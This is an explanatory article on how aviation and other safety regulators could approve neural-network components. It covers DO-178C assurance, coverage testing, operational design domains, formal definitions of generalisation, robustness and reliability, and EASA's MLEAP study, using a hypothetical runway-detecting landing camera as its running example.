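# Measuring robustness, reliability and generalisation in machine-learning systems for safety approval

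## What safety approval demands and why learned systems do not fit it

Safety approval, or certification, is a formal decision by a public authority or an independent assessor that a product meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft, cars and medical devices all need some form of it before they reach the public. Manufacturers now want to give these products components that learn their behaviour from data, such as neural networks that find runways in camera images or mark suspected tumours on scans. Engineers can estimate how well a learned component's performance carries over to new data (generalisation), how well it performs when inputs are disturbed or unusual (robustness), and how often it will fail in use (reliability). It is hard to base a safety decision on these measurements because the approval process was developed around software that people write line by line.

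Aviation has the most detailed public record of the problem. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about a product, or about how it was built, to support claims about its safety. In some industries the manufacturer writes out that argument as an assurance case (also called a safety case) and has some freedom to choose its methods. This freedom can be dangerous. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. Civil aviation relies mostly on standards for its software. A committee decides in advance what evidence the applicant must produce, but the argument linking that evidence to safety stays largely unwritten. When a new technology cannot supply a required piece of evidence, the applicant and the authority therefore have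 to work out what it was for.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) judge software as part of an aircraft, engine or other equipment, not by itself. The applicant and the authority first agree which regulations and special conditions apply, and the applicant then proposes how to show compliance. The usual route for software is DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American industry body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Under EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an applicant who takes this route must meet every objective for the software's level, submit a set of documents and make the remaining records available on request. An applicant may take another route if they can show equivalent safety.

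Who makes the decision differs in other industries. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while in Europe a national authority approves each type. Medical devices go through the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and, for the riskier classes, through independent assessors called notified bodies in the European Union.

### Severity, failure rates and assurance levels

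The amount of evidence an authority requires depends on how severe the consequences of failure could be. Under the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the applicant identifies each failure condition and classifies it by its effects. A failure condition is a harmful state that one or more failures or errors could cause. Its class determines how often it may occur and the assurance level, which is how rigorously the software must be developed and checked. In *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini list the number of DO-178C objectives at each level alongside the corresponding rates of occurrence.

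| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
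| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, derives the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident rates. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of those. New designs should do no worse, which gives a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Dividing that among an assumed hundred potentially catastrophic conditions leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. Rushby gives a second derivation, in which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours and so, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, should have about one such accident at most. Modern fleets are far larger. Five thousand aircraft on the same schedule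 would fly about 500 million hours, and if all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, they would have about fifty accidents. The number is a convention, and the FAA treats it as an aid to engineering judgement. The FAA also requires that no single failure have a catastrophic result, however improbable that failure is.

The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar scale of safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes ISO 26262 as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The levels in ISO 26262 run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest.

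A component's level depends on what it is used for. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, examines a network that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Level D is enough if the network only informs pilots, who still look out of the window. The paper assigns level C if the output can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking. In an aircraft that taxies by itself, the same function needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

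### How conventional software earns approval

No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing. Rushby, in *High-Assurance SW*, puts the time on test at 114,000 years, or about a billion hours. For hardware, engineers can instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. Software has no such parts. It does not wear out, and in exactly the same circumstances it either always fails or never does. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to a software level, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) emphasise in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, and a safety analyst may not treat the level as a failure rate.

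Specialists disagree about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to software failure. Rushby argues that it does, because the circumstances that trigger a bug arise at random, and IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing. Daniels and Tudor reply that the statistics assume the same chance of success on every run, an assumption real programs violate. For example, a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and give a wrong answer on the next run. The dispute matters for learned components because engineers almost always express the performance of these components as a statistic.

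Instead of a rate, the authority accepts development assurance, which is evidence that disciplined work has found and removed errors. The FAA reasons that exhaustive tests can fully characterise a simple device, but a complex one has too many states to test. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that DO-178C requires a developer to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines and the test results. This tracing shows that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra.

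Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, as a check on the tests themselves. Testers write their cases from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those cases have reached. Level C requires every statement to run at least once, and level B requires every decision to come out both true and false. Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the subject of *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). Suppose a program should sound a warning when the aircraft is below 150 metres *and* its landing gear is up, but the programmer has typed "or" by mistake.

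| Test | Below 150 m? | Gear up? | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | Silence | Warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | Silence | Warning |
| 4 | No | No | Silence | Silence |

Tests 1 and 4 satisfy level B because the decision is true in one and false in the other, but they miss the error. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays fixed. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the altitude and tests 1 and 3 for the gear, so three tests suffice, and two of them expose the error. For ten conditions joined in this way, eleven tests are enough, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

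Rushby points out that the criterion has purposes beyond thorough testing. Tests derived from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Code that no such test can reach may be a leftover that could one day run and do something nobody intended.

All this evidence concerns whether the software is correct, while the safety targets are failure rates, so it is unclear why meeting 71 objectives instead of 62 should make a failure ten thousand times rarer. Littlewood and colleagues answer that assurance increases confidence that the software contains no faults at all, and software without faults never fails, however long it flies. The accident record gives this some support. In 2011, Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to software error, though he also credited the industry's conservatism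 and its habit of learning from accidents. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show the limit of the method, because the flight-control software did what its specification required, but the specification let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor.

### What training changes

A hypothetical but typical product is a landing camera in the nose of a small aeroplane. A neural network takes each image and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners, and ordinary code turns those positions into guidance towards the touchdown point.

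A neural network consists of layers of simple units. A common kind of unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Before training, the weights are more or less random. The developers collect runway images and mark the true corners on each. A training program feeds the images through the network, computes a loss (here, the distance between the output corners and the true ones), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. After many thousands of rounds, the developers freeze the weights and install the network in the aircraft, where it does not change in flight. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) covers only this offline, supervised kind of learning,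 as a reasonable first step towards certification. A frozen network is a fixed calculation that gives the same corners for the same image, apart from small differences between computers. The paper describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic, but that randomness is in the sampling of the data and in the training run.

Freezing a trained model only partly helps with safety approval, because the model's behaviour depends far more on its training data than on its programmed instructions. Conventional assurance is designed for systems in which the instructions matter more.

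The first difficulty is with written requirements. The developers of the landing camera can write that the corners must lie within a set number of pixels of their true positions, but they cannot break that down into rules about pixels that a programmer could implement, which is why they need training. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose using carefully specified test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. Dmitriev and colleagues likewise treat their datasets as high-level software requirements. But a set of examples does not specify the correct output for any image outside it. Such a network will also usually get some test images wrong, so its developers know from the start that it is not fault-free. They can keep the requirement by stating it statistically, as a minimum share of correct outputs, but this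 makes an error rate central to the software evidence again, after DO-178C had managed without one.

Traceability fails at the same point. The network in the landing camera may have millions of weights, and it uses different subsets of them for different images. *Formal and Practical Elements* notes that nobody can follow the effect of one weight through to the output, and that no weight derives directly from a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues instead trace the data requirements, tagging each image with those it meets, such as fog or dusk. A reviewer can then check whether the dataset contains foggy images, but not what the network learned from them.

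Code coverage is easy to measure for a neural network but no longer meaningful. The program that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and compare, and nearly all of it runs for any image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The decisions that matter, such as what counts as a runway, depend on the weights, which code coverage does not measure. Cofer (2023) adds that full coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. In ordinary software, according to Rushby, MC/DC does help to expose requirements that lack detail and unreachable code that might do something unintended. Researchers have devised substitutes that count active neurons instead of lines of code, but Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network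 Coverage Measures*, conclude that current ones cannot give the confidence that requirements-based coverage gives for ordinary software.

Testers must also infer how a system will behave in cases between those they have tried. For the gear warning, a tester checks a few altitudes on either side of 150 metres and can infer the result at 90 metres, because anybody can read the code and see that it contains one comparison. Such inferences sometimes fail in ordinary software too, as the 16-bit counter shows, but a reviewer who reads the program can find the counter and test at its limit. An image of a million pixels with 256 shades each can take 256 to the power of a million forms, and reading a trained model's weights does not show where its output will change. Bezzecchi and colleagues maintain that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, which is mostly true. But Kuwajima and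 colleagues cite image-recognition models that give wrong answers with high confidence after a change too slight for a person to notice, so a correct output on one image does not guarantee a correct output on a nearly identical one.

The industry has officially acknowledged the mismatch. On 30 April 2021 the standards body SAE International issued *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page statement of concerns that compares existing aerospace standards with the way developers build learned systems. EUROCAE published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* and describes it as a gap analysis to prepare for a future standard. According to Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that existing standards are inadequate and that the industry must develop new means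 of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it more mildly, saying that traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*. The milder version seems more accurate, because the usual checks still apply to the landing camera's geometry code, the loops that run the network and the control of software versions, while the gap lies between the requirement and the learned behaviour.

### The landing camera's conditions of use

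Developers who cannot write down how a network should treat pixels can still write down where it should work. That statement is the operational design domain. Dmitriev and colleagues drew one up for their sign reader and turned each line of it into a requirement on the data: three named airports; fair weather, rain, snow and fog; four times of day; distances of 10 to 16 metres; and set ranges for the camera's height and sideways offset. For the landing camera it might read as follows:

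- paved runways with standard markings, free of snow;
- day, or night with the runway lights on;
- fine weather or rain, with visibility of at least five kilometres;
- distances from three kilometres down to 300 metres before the runway;
- a descent angle between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees.

An approach to a snow-covered runway is outside this domain, so the evidence for approval need not cover it as long as something stops the crew from relying on the camera there.

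The domain defines which conditions are included, but not how often each occurs in actual use. Those frequencies are the operational profile, and changing them can change a network's failure rate even if its weights stay the same. In the table below, the shares for operator 1 come from Kuwajima and colleagues, who use them to illustrate a specification for cars; the other figures are hypothetical. A failure is an approach on which the camera's reported corner positions are wrong by more than the permitted distance.

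| Condition | Failures per 100 approaches | Share of approaches, operator 1 | Share of approaches, operator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 0.1 | 40% | 20% |
| Fine, night | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Rain, day | 1.0 | 20% | 30% |
| Rain, night | 4.0 | 10% | 30% |
| **All approaches** | | **0.79 failures per 100** | **1.62 failures per 100** |

Each total is the sum of the failure rates, weighted by their shares. Operator 2 flies the same camera in the same operational design domain but sees twice as many failures, nearly three quarters of them on rainy nights. Conventional software can also fail when conditions change. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 after software from Ariane 4 met flight conditions that the older rocket had never produced. The landing camera's total, though, can change without any hidden fault. A developer who tested the camera on images with operator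 1's mix would report 0.79. To see that this number does not apply to operator 2, an assessor acting for that operator would have to know the mix and the result in each row.

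## Robustness, reliability and generalisation defined

The landing camera failed twice as often for operator 2 as for operator 1, although both used the same network in the same operational design domain. A claim such as "the network is 99% accurate" is therefore incomplete without the inputs it covers, the outputs that count as wrong and the length of use. Claims about generalisation, robustness and reliability specify these details in different ways.

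### Generalisation

Let f be the trained network, x an input and y the correct output for that input. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores each output. The simplest loss for safety purposes is 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for an acceptable one, so that the average loss is the share of unacceptable outputs. The developers have n training examples from some source S, such as flights at certain airports in certain weather. Three quantities follow:

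- training error: E_in = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n
- expected error: E_out = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over all inputs from S, weighted by how often S produces them
- generalisation gap: G = |E_out − E_in|

Nobody can compute the expected error exactly, because it includes inputs that nobody has collected. Developers estimate it from test data that they kept out of training, or they limit the gap with a generalisation bound. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) expresses such a bound as a probability:

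Pr(G < ε) > 1 − δ

If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, and the developers repeatedly collected new training sets of the same size and trained a network on each, the gap would stay below two percentage points for more than 99% of the networks. The aircraft carries only one of these networks, and the bound does not establish whether that network's gap is below two percentage points.

A network can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high error. A network with 30% training error and 31% expected error has a gap of one percentage point, while a far better network with 0% and 5% has a gap of five. The assessor needs to know the expected error, and the gap measures how far the training error understates it.

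Authors also disagree about what counts as new data. EASA restricts it to data from the same distribution as the training set. The *MLEAP final deliverable* (2024), which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for EASA, requires acceptable performance on unseen inputs from the operational design domain. A camera system trained on few rainy nights could meet the narrower definition and still perform badly for an operator who often flies on rainy nights, even though those conditions are inside its domain. Delseny and colleagues instead use "generalisation error" to mean the distance between the best function that the training data allow and the best one that the chosen type of model can represent.

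### Robustness

To define robustness, someone must first choose the disturbances. For each input x, let Δ(x) be the set of disturbed versions for which the correct output stays the same, including x itself. For a runway image, it might contain every version up to 10% brighter or darker, with sensor noise up to a stated limit. Then:

worst-case error: E_rob = the average, over inputs x from S, of the largest ℓ(f(x′), y) for any x′ in Δ(x)

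With a loss of 0 or 1, an image counts as a failure if the network gets any version in its set wrong. Suppose a network gets 5 of 100 undisturbed images wrong, gets another 15 right undisturbed but wrong under some disturbance, and gets the remaining 80 right in every version. Its ordinary error is 5% and its worst-case error is 20%.

The worst-case error is an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs from S under disturbances from the set, however often each one occurs. This is useful because developers rarely know these frequencies. But the limit can be far above the real failure rate, because an image that fails in one version out of a million counts as much as an image that fails in all of them. The figure also means little unless the developers state which disturbances the set contains. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that, for robustness in general, a system's purpose, design and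 surroundings determine which disturbances matter, so a minor change in operating conditions can require a very different test.

Stability is a related but weaker property. A model is stable, in EASA's definition, if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < a, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < b

For the landing camera, a might be a slight change in brightness and b a three-pixel shift in a reported corner. The formula does not include the correct output y, so a camera that places the runway 40 pixels too far left in every version of every image counts as perfectly stable, even though it may be dangerous.

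The same guidance also defines stability for a *learning algorithm*, which is stable if the trained model changes little when the developers replace some training examples or mislabel a few. This kind of stability concerns how repeatable the training is. A finished model can be stable in flight even if a second training run would have produced a rather different model.

### Reliability

For reliability, EASA takes over the definition in ARP 4761, a 1996 guideline on the safety assessment of aircraft systems. It is the probability that an item will do its job throughout a stated period, in stated conditions, without failing. Let q₁ to qₖ be the shares of use that fall in each of k conditions, which together form the operational profile, and let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities of failure in those conditions. Then:

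- probability of failure per use: p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ
- probability of n uses without failure: (1 − p)ⁿ
- probability of t hours without failure, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour: e^(−λt)

The n-use formula assumes that failures are independent. On that assumption, operator 1, with 0.79 failures per 100 approaches, has a 45% chance of completing 100 approaches without a failure, and operator 2, with 1.62, has a 20% chance. Bad weather that lasts for several days would make failures cluster and change both figures.

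Aviation targets are rates per flight hour, so the developer must also convert the error rate per approach into a rate per hour. If each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, operator 1's rate is about 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, roughly four times the 10⁻³ order of magnitude that the FAA tolerates for a minor failure condition. However, the target applies to the failure condition, and other equipment or the crew may prevent a wrong camera output from causing one.

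In one special case, the same number measures both reliability and generalisation. If the source S has the same mix of inputs as actual use, and the loss is 1 for exactly those outputs that count as failures, then the expected error E_out equals the probability of failure per use. Engineers often assume that both conditions hold when they infer a failure rate from a test result.

The second condition depends partly on how terms are defined. In machine learning, an error is a wrong output, but in safety engineering it is a possible cause of failure and, as EASA notes, not a failure itself. If the landing camera processes ten images a second and the guidance code discards isolated outliers, one wrong output need not disturb the approach, but a long run of them will. The developer has to decide whether a "use" is one image or one approach before the failure rate has a meaning.

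### How the properties come apart

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on one particular dataset, and whether it is evidence of the other properties depends on that dataset. If 2% of runway images contain an obstacle, a classifier that should warn of obstacles but answers "clear" to every image is 98% accurate. Its answer never changes, so no disturbance can make its performance worse, and its worst-case error equals its ordinary error of 2%. It also has almost no generalisation gap. With 10,000 training images, chance alone would typically make its training error differ from its expected error by about 0.14 percentage points. Yet it misses every obstacle. Definitions of robustness as *maintaining* performance therefore have a weakness, because a useless system can maintain its performance perfectly. An assessor also needs an absolute limit on the error.

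Now consider an obstacle detector that misses 1% of night scenes and 0.01% of day scenes. The developers train and test it on scenes of which 10% are at night:

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.109%

An operator then uses it where half the scenes are at night:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.01% = 0.505%

Only the detector's reliability has fallen. It fails nearly five times as often as before, but its response to each scene, disturbed or not, is unchanged. It may have had no generalisation gap, because its error on new scenes from the original source could equal its training error.

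Reliability can also be high when robustness is low. Suppose a designed pattern of pixels would make the detector fail on half of all scenes, but the pattern never occurs at the airports where the detector operates. The detector's worst-case error over a set that includes the pattern is at least 50%, but its failure rate in use may be tiny. The importance of this weakness depends on whether somebody might create the pattern deliberately.

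Safety concerns harm, and whether a component causes harm depends on the rest of the system. A landing camera that fails on one approach in a hundred can be safe if it always detects the failure and warns the crew while they can still land by eye. A component can also meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident, as the flight-control software of the 737 MAX did.

### The official lists of properties

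Standards bodies and regulators have drawn up their own lists, which overlap but differ. In 2023, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. A quality model is a structured list of characteristics used to specify and evaluate a product. This one adapts an earlier list for ordinary software, and it includes robustness as a part of reliability.

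Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) object in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes attributes of a whole system with attributes of a learned component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment and resources with other products without harming them. A team that develops only the component cannot test this and can test only related requirements that the system's designers pass down, such as a limit on memory or computing time.

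To separate the two kinds, they collected 163 attributes from three standards and two studies and merged them into 80 groups. Four team members then judged whether each group could be tested on the component alone. Their initial agreement was only moderate, at about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the line is not obvious even to specialists. After discussion, they accepted 44 groups as testable on the component alone and assigned 10 strictly to the whole system. The final model has 30 attributes in seven categories.

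Their criticism applies to reliability. A network's developers can calculate a failure rate, but the people who design and operate the aircraft must supply the operational profile and define failure. In practice, developers may not consider either. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test, accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and no other property exceeded about 6%. The sample was small and by invitation, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry.

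Delseny and colleagues, a working group from mainly French aerospace, railway and car companies and research institutes, organise their white paper around seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Specifiability, explainability and verifiability concern whether people can state, understand and check what a network should do, so an error rate does not measure them. Resilience is a system's ability to keep operating after a fault or error.

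EASA's central term is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. The applicant must show that planned activities have found and corrected errors in that process, that the learned component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that it has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The applicant addresses reliability, which the definition does not mention, by measuring the model's performance on the test data and passing the result to the safety assessment.

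The FAA, which puts more weight on evaluating the finished model, has described six characteristics in meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as follows:

- precision: how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data;
- behaviour: what the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended);
- expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions;
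- level of confidence: a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is;
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes;
- data completeness: whether the modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs.

The FAA's use of "precision" can mislead, because in machine learning the word usually means the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. The FAA's precision is close to a measure of training error, and comparing it with the expected error roughly gives the generalisation gap. The table below roughly matches the lists by topic.

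| Matter for the assessor | Delseny and colleagues | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new data | Probabilistic assessment | Generalisation | Expected error |
| Effect of small input changes | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
| Rare, unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Robustness | Robustness in adverse conditions | Behaviour |
| Match between data and conditions of use | Data quality and representativeness | Completeness and representativeness | Data completeness |
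| Failure rate in use | Probabilistic assessment | Reliability, through the safety assessment | No separate entry |

### Why ISO/IEC and EASA divide robustness differently

ISO/IEC defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which covers both a slightly noisy image and a blizzard. EASA's general definition is almost the same but refers to "all foreseeable conditions". Its objectives for applicants, however, separate the trained model's stability under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from its robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include edge cases, in which one operating parameter has a rare value; corner cases, in which two or more do; inputs from outside the training distribution; and adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP* (2024),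 say the main conceptual difference between the two vocabularies is that EASA reserves "robustness" for adverse inputs and associates "stability" with regular ones, while ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for both.

The difference probably arises because the two bodies write their documents for different purposes. ISO/IEC defines terms for AI systems of every kind and cannot assume that a system has a precise domain of use. EASA expects each applicant to state an operational design domain, with a range and a distribution for every parameter, so it has a basis for calling some inputs regular and others rare. Its objectives also specify what evidence applicants are to produce. A developer can test stability by adding noise to existing images, but may need new flights or simulations to test the camera in fog.

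Even so, EASA's stability objective covers edge and corner cases as well as ordinary ones, so an image of a runway in rare fog falls under both stability and robustness. The formulas suggest a better way to separate the two properties. A stability test compares the output for the foggy image with the output for a slightly altered copy, whereas a robustness test compares the original output with the runway's true position. ISO/IEC's wording does not specify which comparison a tester should make, so a developer could present evidence of stability as evidence of robustness.

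The terminology is also still changing. EASA's glossary divides its robustness objectives into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, but the *MLEAP final deliverable* quotes the division as model stability and robustness in adverse conditions, possibly because it was based partly on a draft. It also reports finding no proper definition of algorithmic stability in ISO/IEC's documents. ISO/IEC (2023) does treat stability as part of assessing robustness in standard 24029-2, on formal methods, and a draft of the next part defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Read literally, that is stricter than EASA's definition, which permits a small change in output. It suits a classifier that outputs "obstacle" or "clear" better than a camera that outputs positions in pixels. EASA (2026) has put a third issue of its guidance out for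 consultation.

An assessor can work with either vocabulary if the applicant states the set of disturbances, what the testers compared, and the largest error or change they accepted.

### From a good measurement to approval

Suppose that the developer of the landing camera reports a low failure rate on a set of test approaches and asks an authority to approve the camera on that basis. The claim that the camera will fail rarely enough in service follows only with the help of five premises:

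1. **The test data represent use.** The test approaches contain the same kinds of conditions as actual flights, in about the same proportions.
2. **The sample is large enough for the target rate.** The number of test approaches supports a claim about failures as rare as the safety target requires, with the confidence that the authority expects.
3. **The metric counts the errors that cause harm.** An output that could endanger the aircraft counts as a failure in the test, and a good average score does not hide it.
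4. **The deployed model behaves as the tested one did.** Converting the network for the aircraft's computer, and connecting it to the real camera and the guidance code, has not changed its outputs in any way that matters.
5. **The conditions of use stay as assumed.** Airports, weather, cameras and operators' habits remain close enough to those behind the test for as long as the approval lasts.

If all five premises hold, the rate of harmful failures in service is below the target, with the stated confidence. Premises 1 and 2 turn a result on a finite dataset into an estimate for actual use, and premise 3 links that estimate to safety. Premises 4 and 5 extend the estimate from the developer's laboratory to the aircraft and from the day of the test to later years. A generalisation bound can contribute to premise 2 by limiting how far the error on a sample may differ from the expected error.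 Evidence of robustness can limit the damage if premise 1, 4 or 5 is slightly false, provided that the difference between test and use lies within the disturbances the developers considered.

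## Whether the tests cover the conditions of use and the network

A failure rate measured on test approaches applies to actual flights only if the test data resemble the conditions of those flights. Assessors judge this by whether the dataset is complete and representative. EASA treats a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the inputs the system will meet. For the landing camera, a complete dataset has enough approaches in every condition, however rare, and a representative one includes each condition about as often as the operator meets it.

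The two requirements conflict when a condition is rare. Suppose the sun is low behind the runway on one approach in 1,000, and the camera fails on 20% of those approaches and on 0.2% of the rest. Its failure rate in use is then:

0.999 × 0.2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.22%

A representative set of 1,000 approaches contains about one with a low sun, which is too few to detect the camera's 20% failure rate in that condition. If the developers add 99 more, they can measure that rate, but low sun then makes up 9% of the set. The plain average failure rate over all 1,099 approaches is 2.0%, nine times the true rate.

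In testing, the developers can correct for this by measuring the failure rate in each condition separately and weighting it by that condition's share of use, as in the calculation for the two operators. This works only for conditions they have listed and whose frequency they know. The same conflict arises with training data, because a network that sees one low-sun approach among 1,000 will probably not learn to handle it.

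### Counting combinations of conditions

If the operational design domain has ten conditions, such as weather, time of day and runway surface, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one simulated approach a minute, testing each combination once would take more than 18 years.

Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every *pair* of values. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in all. A single test covers 45 of them. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two conditions have 25 combinations between them, and the following scheme needs only 50:

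1. Number the values of each condition from 0 to 4, and group the ten conditions into five couples.
2. Let a and b each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests. Both conditions in the first couple take the value a, and those in the other couples take b, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b. Where a result exceeds 4, subtract 5 until it does not. Any two of these formulas produce every pair of values exactly once, so the tests cover all pairs of conditions from different couples.
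3. Run another 25 tests in which the first condition in each couple takes the value a and the second takes b. These cover the pairs inside the couples.

Fifty tests can still cover at most 40% of the 15,000 combinations of *three* values. The method also assumes that a faulty combination causes a failure every time it occurs. This is often true of ordinary software, but the landing camera fails on only 4% of rainy nights, so a single test on a rainy night would miss the problem 96% of the time. For a learned component, each combination includes many different images, so it needs many tests. The scheme also uses every value equally often, so its results are a poor guide to the average failure rate in use until somebody weights them.

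### Measuring the distance between two datasets

An assessor who knows the mix of conditions in the test data and in actual use can calculate how far apart they are. Let t₁ to tₖ be the shares of the k conditions in the test data, and q₁ to qₖ their shares in use. One common measure, the total variation distance, is:

d = ½ × (|t₁ − q₁| + … + |tₖ − qₖ|)

It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no conditions. For the landing camera's two operators it is ½ × (20% + 10% + 10% + 20%) = 30%, so 30% of operator 1's approaches would have to move to another condition to match operator 2's mix.

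If the failure rate within each condition stays the same, the overall rates in testing and in service can differ by at most the distance d times the gap between the rates in the best and worst conditions. Here that limit is 0.30 × (4.0 − 0.1) = 1.17 failures per 100 approaches, and the actual difference is 0.83. An assessor who doesn't know the rate in each condition has to allow for a gap of 100 percentage points, which raises the limit to 30 percentage points, too large to be useful. Guaranteeing agreement to within one failure in 100,000 approaches would then require a distance of about one in 100,000, and nobody knows the mix of conditions in service that precisely.

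Many datasets have no labels for weather or lighting. Developers can instead use another trained network to convert each image or recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distances between embeddings. These distances depend on which features the second network picks up, and those may not be the ones that matter for safety.

### What MLEAP found when it tried the tools

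EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year study, to find out which methods applicants could use to meet its objectives for learned components. The MLEAP Consortium published its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, in May 2024. The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. The study examined generalisation bounds, robustness and data, which is the subject of the report's fourth chapter. Airbus and Numalis both stand to gain if authorities approve learned systems, which makes that chapter's negative findings more credible.

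The partners worked with three applications:

| Application | Task of the learned component | Target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic speech | Transcribe radio exchanges between controllers and pilots | At most 10% of words wrong | 75,836 recordings in one of the trials |
| Aircraft damage inspection | Find dents and lightning-strike marks in photographs | 95% accuracy | 5,225 photographs for dents, 37 for lightning |
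| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Tell a drone whether and how sharply to turn | Reproduce existing lookup tables | About 600 million table entries |

The partners first reviewed more than 80 publications and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness or representativeness. Some concern the system's requirements, such as its intended level of performance. Others concern how data is handled, such as sampling and labelling, or qualities of the data, such as the balance between classes. The partners then chose the methods that looked usable. They tried most of these methods on small, familiar datasets and some on larger ones, then applied the suitable methods to the aviation data.

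One of the clearer results came from a search that uses each sample's labels to list combinations of conditions with fewer samples than a chosen minimum. In the speech data, women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents fell below that minimum, so a developer would know to test the transcriber on such speakers. The method depends on good labels, however. Many recordings did not identify the speaker's role, and the damage photographs had too few labels for the search to be useful.

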